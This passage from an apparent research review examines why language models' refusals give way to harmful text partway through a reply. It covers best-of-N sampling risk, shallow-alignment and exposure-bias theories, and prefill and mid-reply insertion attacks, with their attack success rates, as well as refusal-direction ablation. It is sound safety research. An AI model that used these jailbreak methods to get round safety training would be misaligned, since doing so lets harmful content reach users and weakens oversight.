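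Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by letting p vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately:

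1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under this formula, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks as a power of N, at a speed set by α. This is slower than the exponential decline that would occur if every request had the same p. A small α means that many requests have a risk close to zero.

Variation in risk between requests makes a large difference even when the average risk is the same. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average risk per reply is 9.1%, as in the two-token example at T = 2. Ten draws then produce a non-refusal for 41% of requests, rather than the 62% expected if the risk were uniform. After 100 draws, about 26% of requests have still produced only refusals; under uniform risk, fewer than one in 10,000 would. In tests on deliberate attacks, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates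 at 1,000 attempts. Their method had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Concentrated risk also explains why Larsen needed a median of two attempts to get a complying reply from the combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one. These were only 454 of the 3,504 combinations, and half of them must have complied about half the time or more. With 20 replies per prompt, Larsen could not detect the rare failures that Angell and colleagues found by drawing thousands.

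Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the alteration. If the altered version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counted as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

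This could make the large study needed to measure reversals more practical. A researcher would count only replies that refuse first and then comply, and would apply the same correction. The sampling would have to change, however, because Angell and colleagues' altered model could write the start of a reply before the original took over, which makes an opening refusal less likely. To find reversals efficiently, the original model would have to write the refusal and the altered model would have to continue from there.

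## Why training can leave the rest of a refusal unprotected

Safety training can teach a model to start a refusal without teaching it much about what to do if harmful text appears later in the reply. One of the two main explanations, the exposure-bias theory, is that a model learns only from correct text and so handles its own mistakes badly. This predicts that replies get worse as they get longer. The other, the shallow-alignment theory, is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest to the base model's existing behavior. This predicts that both refusals and harmful text will usually continue once they have started. The evidence fits the shallow-alignment theory better, but that theory explains why harmful text continues much better than it explains why it starts.

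### Teacher forcing and compounding errors

Exposure bias comes from teacher forcing, which means training a model to predict each token from the correct text before it. Suppose an example reads "I cannot help with that", and after "I" the model gives "can" a higher probability than "cannot". The loss rises, but the next prediction still starts from "I cannot". The example therefore doesn't train the model to continue from "I can", which it would have to do if it generated "can" in use.

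*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning implies that "all preceding steps are correct", so a model that makes a mistake treats it as correct and builds on it. Refusals are an extreme case because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people would hardly ever write an example reply that starts to give harmful help and then refuses. A model trained on human examples therefore sees almost no demonstrations of recovery.

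In the simplest argument that errors build up, every token has the same chance of error, e. A reply of n tokens is then error-free with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, the same formula used in the earlier example of a constant risk per token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this version of the argument to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and notes that it is accurate only if errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a language model reads its own earlier output at every step.

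Exposure bias is the stronger claim that one error makes further errors more likely. The worst case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose the program has a 0.1% chance of error at each step while it is on the expert's path, but errs at every step once it has left the path. Over 200 steps it makes about 19 errors on average, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. Over 400 steps it makes about 71, nearly four times as many, because errors in the worst case grow roughly with the square of the length.

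One early remedy was scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015. During training, it gradually replaces the example's real tokens with the model's own predictions, so the model gets practice with flawed text. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) summarises later research, including work questioning how large the problem is in open-ended writing.

Measuring exposure bias requires separating it from ordinary errors, which also add up over a long reply. *DistillLens* (2026) does this for a small "student" model that learns to imitate a larger "teacher". R(l) is the student's total divergence from the teacher over l tokens of the student's own text, and ε(l) is its average divergence per token when it continues the teacher's text instead. The excess error is then:

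[R(l) − l × ε(l)] / [l × ε(l)]

If the student diverges from the teacher by 0.10 per token on the teacher's text, ordinary error adds up to 10 over 100 tokens. A total of 13 on the student's own text would then be an excess of 30%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that the gap between the two totals widens with length in models that handle both images and text. The same extra divergence at every token would also widen the gap, so this result doesn't show that divergence per token increases.

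### Tests on small and large models

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of exposure bias in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages of 20 to 60 tokens, some from real articles and others written by the model itself. If exposure bias were serious, the model should do clearly better after real text, and the gap should widen with longer passages.

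It did only slightly better. Automatic scores for quality and diversity differed by about 1% or less, and the gap did not clearly grow with length. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, put the quality gap at 0.02 to 0.04 points. They found a larger gap in how well a continuation fitted the preceding text, at 0.11 to 0.13 points or about 3%, but that also did not grow with length. Some gap was to be expected here because a flawed passage is harder to continue consistently.

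He and colleagues then shuffled the words of the real passages. Continuations of intact passages scored about 6% higher than those of shuffled ones at 20 tokens, and about 10% higher at 60. But the difference shrank as the model wrote more text after the shuffled words. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it may stop errors from accumulating.

Self-recovery in this sense is a return to normal prose, not to safe text. The raters looked for grammatical, informative and logical writing, and a harmful answer can be all three. The ability to return from scrambled words to fluent language therefore does not lead a model to abandon a fluent harmful answer. The models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse.

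Newer tests on much larger models showed a stronger effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. The researchers edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even to a wrong total, so an old mistake did not automatically cause a new one.

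Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that this comes from the same skill that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A history full of wrong answers is good evidence that the next answer will be wrong too, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

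The difference between the two studies may be due to the task. A Wikipedia article has many acceptable continuations, and the model's own passages were only slightly worse than real ones. In the running-total task, each turn has one right answer, and the researchers inserted definite mistakes. Difficulty probably matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a written counter that stayed accurate where the running total failed, and notes that the counter only had to go up by one each time.

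Harmful text in a reply strongly indicates what kind of text comes next, so it is more like a history of wrong answers than a clumsy Wikipedia passage. Self-conditioning is therefore a plausible cause of persistence. However, the experiment used arithmetic over many turns and did not test safety.

### Training on the model's own replies

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the software had removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Working out each turn afresh would not help prevent a reversal in the middle of a reply, where the model has to continue one uninterrupted text.

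Reinforcement learning should in principle reduce exposure bias, because the model writes whole replies and learns from their scores. Its training text therefore includes its own mistakes. Direct preference optimization usually lacks this advantage because it trains on stored pairs of replies.

According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a model that learns from its own samples can reinforce only behaviour that it already produces. Qi and colleagues apply the same logic to refusals. Once a model almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for failing to recover from one. If one reply in 10,000 started harmfully, a training run of 100,000 replies would contain about ten chances to learn recovery. If the model recovered in one of those ten, it would have a single successful recovery to learn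 from.

The same limit can also be useful. In one environment from *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit their task in harmful ways, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. Safety training had made the harmful behaviour too rare for reinforcement learning to find and reward.

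### Where safety training changes a model

Evidence for shallow alignment comes from comparing a safety-trained model with its base model, one token at a time. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If both models read the same text, and the safety-trained model gives each possible next token v a probability a(v) while the base model gives it b(v), the divergence is:

KL = Σᵥ a(v) × ln[a(v) / b(v)]

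The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the safety-trained model gives the refusing token a 99% probability while the base model gives it 30%. The divergence is about 1.14. If the base model also gave it 99%, the divergence would be zero, even though both models would almost certainly refuse.

Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused to generate a harmful answer to each of their 330 test instructions. They then ran these answers through the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, and measured how much the two versions' predictions for each token diverged. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

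The divergence was measured on harmful answers rather than refusals, so it shows how little safety training had changed the models' predictions once a harmful answer was under way. This helps explain why models persist with a harmful answer, but it doesn't show how likely they were to leave a refusal.

A model can pass a normal safety test even if training changes only the opening of its replies. The probability of a harmful reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so cutting the first token's probability to near zero makes the whole reply very unlikely, even if the later tokens' probabilities don't change. Human preferences may encourage this shortcut. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the differences that mark one reply as better than another are often concentrated in the early tokens.

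The shortcut works only if the base model can continue a refusal by itself. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving base models the first words of a refusal and counting how many of the finished replies were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
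| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models mostly kept refusing, and a more explicit opening made refusal more likely. This is natural, since in ordinary writing people who say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. The exceptions look like reversals, but the researchers supplied the opening words, and some of the shorter openings could also begin a sentence that isn't a refusal.

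The safety-trained versions gave no harmful replies after any of these openings. With 330 instructions, their true rate is probably below about 0.9%, while the Llama base model's rate was 16.4% after "I cannot". Safety training must therefore have changed some of what the models write after the opening words, at least within a refusal. The shallow-alignment theory is more convincing as a claim about harmful text than as a claim that training leaves every later token unchanged.

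### The consistency argument

Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason, based on gradients, why the effect of training would stop at the opening of a refusal. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It decides how far to move them using the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. A token with a gradient close to zero has almost no effect on what the model learns.

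The gradient of the training loss with respect to the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The size falls from 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05 to 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. If the base model already gives high probability to the tokens in the rest of a refusal, training on them should change little.

Lyu and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem in four steps:

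1. They define autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any margin ε above zero, there is a position t_c in each text after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful replies in safety training data.
2. They examine how the probabilities respond to the logits. Raising token i's logit changes its own probability at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and token j's at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. When one token's probability is close to 1, all these rates are close to zero. The sum of their squares is less than 2ε.
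3. They extend this to the network's parameters. If the logits' sensitivity to the parameters is at most C, the sensitivity of the late probabilities is less than C√(2ε).
4. They repeat the calculation over many training updates, for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Each update weakens the consistency slightly, but with a small enough learning rate (the size of the updates), the late probabilities stay within a chosen distance of the base model's.

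The third step matters because the same parameters produce every token in a reply, so an update prompted by the opening could in principle alter the later tokens too. Lyu and colleagues' bound rules out a large change to those later tokens if they are already nearly certain.

Taken literally, the definition covers every finite reply, because t_c could lie beyond the last token. The theorem is therefore informative only if the model becomes nearly certain early in the reply. It also requires the learning rate to shrink as the number of updates grows, so it does not cover long or aggressive training.

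### What the measured probabilities imply

The base models are far less certain than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the actual next tokens in refusals and harmful replies to 256 harmful instructions. The average probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They present this as a softer version of consistency, arguing that 0.5 is high for an exact token because the same thing can usually be said in many ways.

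That is a reasonable point about language, but the theorem no longer provides a useful limit. With p = 0.5, ε is at least 0.5, so √(2ε) is at least 1, and the quantity it bounds in the softmax step is always below 1 anyway. The gradient on the correct token's logit also falls only to 0.5, instead of 0.01. Even if an average probability of 0.5 hides a mixture of very likely and very unlikely tokens, the average gradient is still 0.5, because it is one minus the average probability.

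Later tokens also greatly outnumber early ones. If the first five tokens of a 325-token refusal each have a gradient of size 0.95 and the rest each have 0.5, the sizes add up to about 5 for the opening and 160 for the remainder. Gradients from different tokens can partly cancel, so these sums don't measure their total effect, but they make it hard to conclude that the later tokens contribute almost nothing.

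The argument is stronger when applied to safe and harmful continuations instead of exact tokens. Suppose that at some point in a refusal, the training example's next token has a probability of 0.5, other tokens that would continue the refusal share 0.499, and a pivot into a harmful answer has 0.001. The gradient on the logit of any token other than the example's equals that token's probability. Training therefore pushes down the harmless alternatives with a combined strength of 0.499, and the pivot with only 0.001. Here the model mostly learns to prefer one wording of the refusal over another.

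This version assumes only that a harmful turn is unlikely once a refusal has started, and Qi and colleagues' base-model results support that assumption. It also suggests why a small risk of such a turn could remain after training. As harmful turns become rarer, each training example does less to reduce them further. These small corrections still add up over many examples, so the risk can fall below its original level.

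Qi and colleagues measured gradients at each token position, but in training that removes safety rather than adds it. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the loss and gradients were much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. This fits the 1 − p rule, because a safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the start of a harmful answer and much higher probabilities to the tokens that follow.

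### A second proof, for reinforcement learning

Lyu and colleagues' theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for its whole reply. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a separate proof for this case. It assigns every complete reply a harm score between 0 and 1, and defines h_t as the expected score given the first t tokens. A position contributes to learning only to the extent that the choice of token there changes h_t. Its contribution is the covariance between h_t and the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability.

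If the first few tokens completely determine whether a reply is harmful, later positions contribute exactly zero. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position that still matters. If a model's replies always continue as they began, the horizon comes right after the opening.

A reversal breaks this assumption, because a reply that opened safely can still become harmful. Suppose a pivot has probability q and raises the expected harm from 0 to 1. By Young's formula, the gradient on the pivot's logit is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50% but only about 0.001 when q is 0.1%. Reinforcement learning should therefore act much more strongly against common reversals than rare ones, much like supervised fine-tuning in the earlier example.

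Young's conclusion that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well it is done, is stronger than the proof supports. Young's estimates of how far each position moves from the base model effectively treat the positions as separate. But all positions share the same parameters, so a position that contributes nothing to an update can still change because of it.

Other kinds of training can change a model's predictions beyond the opening tokens of a reply. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that trains reasoning models to think through safety questions, produced a high KL divergence from the base model throughout replies to safety prompts, while the divergence on general prompts stayed low. KL divergence does not measure whether a change makes a model safer, so this result alone is not evidence of better recovery.

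### The incomplete-learning account

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, agree that models learn too little at later tokens, but give a different reason. They argue that the training signal weakens with distance because later tokens depend on more preceding text, while early tokens also influence everything after them. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones.

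The fall in divergence fits this account and Lyu and colleagues' account equally well. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but the paper's main text reports no measurements of it. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful for transformers, the kind of network these models use. The error at token 200 passes back through the same number of layers as the error at token 2, and the 1 − p rule does not depend on position.

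If distance weakens the training signal late in a reply, the model should learn little from an unexpected token there, but if predictability weakens it, the model should learn a lot because the token has a low probability. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples that switch from harmful text to a refusal, its divergence from the base model rose substantially at later positions. The model can evidently learn from late tokens when they are surprising, which favours the predictability explanation.

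Bach and colleagues also look for signs of unfinished training in "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They found about 45 per position early in harmful contexts and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words. But even a model with complete safety training would have such tokens, because probabilities add up to one and any training that raises some must lower others. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 instruction model, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

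Their strongest evidence comes from lowering the logits of base-favored tokens while Llama 3.1 8B was writing, in proportion to the difference between the two models. This reduced the success rate of an attack that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful reply from 47.5% to 0.2%. Increasing the difference between the models could only help if some safety-relevant difference remained after the harmful opening, so safety training had affected those later positions, but too weakly to stop many of the replies.

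### Persistence and spontaneous entry

Autoregressive consistency, the tendency that keeps a harmful answer going, should also keep a refusal going. A model that has written two sentences of refusal should become more likely to write a third, unless something disturbs it. Lyu and colleagues show that harmful text inserted into a refusal can redirect it, but consistency does not explain why a model would write such text itself.

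Some reversals may begin where a refusal turns to offering a safer alternative. Many refusals do this, often with a word like "instead", and a model trained on them learns that help can follow a refusal. At that point, continuing to refuse and starting to help are both normal ways to proceed, so the earlier refusal gives less protection. If the model then offers something too close to the original request, it has reversed course. This explanation is plausible, but the training studies did not test it.

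Exposure bias could also leave the rest of a refusal unprotected, if small departures from typical refusal wording add up until the text no longer resembles anything in the safety data. But He and colleagues found little sign that errors accumulate in ordinary prose.

The two theories also make opposite predictions about timing. If errors compound, the risk of entry at each token should rise as a refusal gets longer. If consistency dominates, the risk should fall after the opening, perhaps with brief peaks where the reply turns to alternatives. Token-level labels like those described earlier would show which pattern occurs.

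## Experiments that place harmful text in a model's reply

When researchers write harmful text into a model's reply, most models continue it, even if the reply began with a refusal. These experiments are the most direct evidence about whether models persist with harmful text or recover from it. They don't measure how often a model would write the harmful text itself, because the researchers supply it.

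### How the experiments work

Researchers supply the first part of a reply, usually taken from another model's harmful answer, and let the model being tested write the rest. They then check whether the continuation is harmful or returns to a refusal.

A model continues from prefilled text just as it would from text it had generated itself, so if it fails to recover from a particular prefill, it would also fail after generating the same text.

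The studies differ in how much text they insert, where they insert it, how much of the model's continuation they evaluate, and what method they use to determine whether it is harmful. The last two differences make the published figures hard to compare.

### Harmful text at the start of a reply

Qi and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. For each of 330 test instructions, they began the model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and they used GPT-4 to judge the results. The attack success rate was close to zero with no supplied text. It rose to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

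About three-quarters of the increase came from the first five tokens, which fits the theory that safety training mainly protects a reply's opening. The difference between 20 and 40 tokens was smaller than the variation between runs. The rate levelled off at 57%, not far below the 68.6% rate on the same instructions for the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training. The base model would probably have given more harmful replies if it had also started from harmful text, so some of the gap may still be due to safety training.

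Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, used much longer passages to test a defence that works while the model is writing. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests from four standard test sets, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They placed up to 2,500 tokens of these answers in other models' replies and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. The results below are for models without the defence.

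| Model | Test set | Harmful tokens supplied | Refusals in the next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss | AdvBench | 25 | Below 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AdvBench | 100 | Below 25% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | All four | 500 | 0% to 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | All four | Rising to 2,500 | Falls to about 0% to 15% |

The models refused nearly all the AdvBench requests when no text was placed in their replies. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, resisted the supplied text better than the open models, but in most cases it still did not switch to a refusal.

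These results look much worse than those of Qi and colleagues, who found that more than 40% of Llama 2's replies were still safe after 40 harmful tokens. Some of the difference probably comes from the scoring. A search for refusal phrases also counts vague or incoherent text as a failure, whereas Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether the text was harmful.

A third study, by Lyu and colleagues, shows the effect of scoring more clearly. They also supplied harmful openings on the 330 instructions, but scored the replies by checking for refusal phrases. They used a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with some extra training on refusals, which should not have made it more willing to help. Its attack success rate was 75.3% with 25 supplied tokens and 80.4% with 50, roughly 20 points higher than the rates based on GPT-4 scoring at similar lengths.

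### Harmful text after a refusal

The main experiment by Lyu and colleagues is the closest laboratory equivalent of a mid-reply reversal, because the harmful text comes after a refusal. For each harmful request, they took a refusal and a harmful answer from a dataset, cut the refusal off at a random token, and added the first part of the harmful answer. The model then wrote up to 50 more tokens. They counted the attack as a success if these tokens contained none of the refusal phrases on their list.

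The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, a 2024 model with 9 billion parameters. It generally succeeded more often as the harmful span got longer, but ten tokens, or about seven words, could be enough to redirect a reply.

Comparing the insertion results with results for the same amount of harmful text at the start of a reply shows whether the refusal gave any protection. Lyu and colleagues give exact figures for this comparison only for the version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with extra training. That training used refusals to 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

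| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success after part of a refusal | Attack success at the start of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 84.3% |

The two rates never differ by more than two percentage points, which is within the normal variation between runs. The refusal therefore gave no measurable protection once at least 25 harmful tokens followed it. Short refusals probably don't explain this, because only about 15% of random cuts would fall within the first 50 tokens of a refusal as long as Llama 2's earlier 325-token example.

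When Qi and colleagues gave base models the first few words of a refusal, the models mostly kept refusing, so those words clearly influence what comes next. Surprisingly, a short harmful span seems to cancel that influence, possibly because a model's next words depend mainly on the most recent part of its reply.

Models may also continue the harmful span because it agrees with the user's request, which is still in the input. The refusal is then the only text that favours a safe answer. Researchers could test this explanation against recency by inserting a harmless span about an unrelated topic, a control that Lyu and colleagues did not run. If models continued that span just as readily, recency would be the better explanation.

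They also averaged the results over all the random positions, so any difference between a harmful span after five tokens of refusal and one after 200 would not be visible. Because the cuts ignored sentence boundaries, many spans must have started mid-sentence. In a natural reversal, the model would be more likely to finish its sentence and continue with a word like "However". That smoother transition might make the harmful text easier to continue, since an abrupt break could be a sign that something has gone wrong.

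### How soon models recover

A 50-token test can't detect a recovery that comes later. If 80% of replies contain no refusal within 50 tokens, and the chance of recovery is the same at every token, that chance is about 0.45% per token, and 74% of replies would recover within 300 tokens. The high attack success rates would then mostly show that models recover slowly.

The results for longer passages in *Any-Depth Alignment* make this unlikely. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9b-it refused within the next 50 tokens in at most 1.3% of cases, or about 0.03% per token. In the insertion experiment, which tested Gemma and one other model, up to a quarter of replies recovered within 50 tokens of a much shorter span. Recovery apparently becomes less likely as harmful text accumulates, so a model that doesn't turn back early probably won't turn back at all.

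This estimate has a weakness, because another model wrote all 500 tokens. On some requests, Gemma might have turned back earlier if it had written the reply itself. For those requests, the test measures recovery from a situation that would not arise in practice. Removing them would probably lower the rate of late recovery further, because Gemma recovers less readily on the requests that remain.

The real models also recover much less often than the invented model described earlier, which had a 5% chance of turning back after each harmful token. That model would recover within 50 tokens in about 92% of replies, compared with fewer than 25% in the insertion experiment.

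Refusal phrases are as crude a measure of recovery as they are of refusal. Lyu and colleagues define a more precise measure, which compares the probabilities of a harmful continuation h and a refusal r after the same text:

Φ = log P(h | text so far) − log P(r | text so far)

A positive Φ means that the model gives the harmful continuation a higher probability than the refusal. With natural logarithms, a value of 2.3 means that the harmful continuation is about ten times as likely. Longer passages have lower probabilities, so a fair comparison also has to adjust for length. Lyu and colleagues used a length-adjusted version to select examples for their training method but did not report its values for unmodified models. Those values would show how the preference for harmful text changes with each added token, including in replies where the model never writes a refusal phrase.

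### Supplied and spontaneous entry

The researchers added the harmful text, so an attack success rate of 75% does not mean that 75% of refusals would turn into harmful answers on their own. If a model wrote such text in one of every 1,000 refusals and continued it 80% of the time, only 0.08% of its refusals would become lasting reversals.

Llama-2-7B-Chat is very unlikely to abandon a refusal on its own, but it rarely returns to one after someone else inserts harmful text into its reply. It gave no harmful replies when Qi and colleagues supplied only the opening words of a refusal, but it failed to recover in more than 75% of cases in Lyu and colleagues' insertion tests.

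Lyu and colleagues do not report results for refusals that were cut short with nothing added. That condition would also have measured how often the model turns to harmful text on its own, as the resampling test proposed earlier would.

A model may continue inserted harmful text at a different rate than harmful text it started itself. Researchers insert the text into every refusal, but a model would start writing it mainly in response to requests it was already close to answering. Suppose 10% of requests are borderline, and for these the model has a 1% chance of starting harmful text and continues it 95% of the time. For all other requests, it has a 0.01% chance of starting and continues 75% of the time. An insertion experiment would give an average continuation rate of 77%. When the model started the text itself, the rate would be 93%, because most of those cases would come from borderline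 requests.

There could also be a bias in the other direction. The inserted spans come from complete harmful answers, so they commit the reply to a clear course. A model's own lapse might be vaguer, such as a safer alternative that gradually gets too close to the original request. The model might turn back from that more easily than from the start of a set of instructions.

### Newer and larger models

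Lyu and colleagues published the insertion experiment in 2026, using small models that were already old by then. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, but only after giving it additional safety training. It is therefore unclear whether a refusal would have more effect on a much larger or newer model.

More recently, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested the effect of harmful text at the start of a reply on 50 publicly downloadable models from six providers. All 50 produced harmful replies. Two judge models assessed replies of up to 4,096 tokens without seeing the supplied text, which avoids the main problems with short continuations and refusal phrases.

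For six large recent models, the most effective type of prefill produced a harmful reply for between 74% and more than 90% of requests in most cases. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, was more resistant. A request counted as successful if any of five attempts worked, so a rate of 74% could mean an average success rate per attempt of anywhere from about 15% to 74%. The results therefore show that someone who keeps trying will usually succeed, but they are weaker evidence of how likely a model is to recover in any one reply.

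Not all of these failures depended on a prefill. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without one, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of requests. By this measure, a prefill can have made the difference for at most the remaining 17%. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more reliably without a prefill, but the most effective type of prefill succeeded on more than 90% of requests.

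Larger models were generally no more resistant to prefills than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were less resistant. However, this comparison counted an attack on a request as successful if any of 115 prefills worked. Most models had attack success rates close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. A larger model could recover twice as often in individual replies and still have almost the same attack success rate.

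Outside researchers can no longer run these tests on Anthropic's newest models through its public interface, so they would need Anthropic's help to repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 results on those models. In 2025, Anthropic recommended prefilling to developers to control a reply's format or keep a character consistent, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. A request with a prefill now returns an error on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as it did on Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Sonnet 5.

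Fable 5.2 also restricts some related experiments. Developers are told to leave out the temperature setting, and some values return an error, which makes it harder to study how sampling affects refusals. By default, a request fails if a researcher edits earlier messages in a conversation but sends back the model's original reasoning that followed them.

Blocking prefills prevents customers from supplying the start of a harmful reply, but it doesn't change the probabilities that the model assigns to its own next tokens. If Fable 5.2 wrote harmful text partway through a refusal, the block would not help it recover.

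## What happens inside the model when refusal gives way

When a model continues harmful text that someone has placed in its reply, its hidden states still represent the request as harmful. The continuation seems to depend mainly on ordinary text prediction, because a model with no safety training uses the preceding words in much the same way. Most of this evidence comes from small open models and from replies that someone else began, so it explains why a model continues a harmful answer better than why it starts one.

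### Hidden states, probes and interventions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head computes weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier token. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes every token separately. The last token's final hidden state determines the logits for the next token.

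A linear probe tests whether hidden states contain a particular piece of information. Researchers record the hidden state h for many prompts, label each prompt harmful or harmless, and fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

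A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the information affects the reply, researchers change the hidden states or switch off a component while the model runs. They also need a control, such as a random change of the same size, because almost any large disturbance can alter a reply.

### The refusal direction

The best-known intervention on refusal dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's hidden states over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then took the difference:

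r = mean(h for harmful instructions) − mean(h for harmless instructions)

This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts, r. Removing the part of every hidden state that lay along r stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

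The result suggested that refusal depends on something surprisingly simple, and the method became a standard research tool. In 2026, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* still used it to extract refusal directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and cautioned that r might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

Their experiments changed the hidden states at every token in both the prompt and the reply, so they don't show where in a reply the refusal signal matters, which is the main question for a mid-reply reversal.

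### The request still registers as harmful

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied timing by comparing what happens inside a model with and without a prefill. The main tests used four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A short prefilled phrase of agreement made each of them comply with nearly every harmful request.

A probe at the last token of the prompt separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.990 in every model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the requests the model complied with after the prefill had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

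The prefill could not have lowered these scores. It comes after the prompt, and a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt's hidden states are the same with or without the prefill. The probe does show that the harm signal was strong to begin with, so a failure to detect that the request was harmful does not explain why the model complied.

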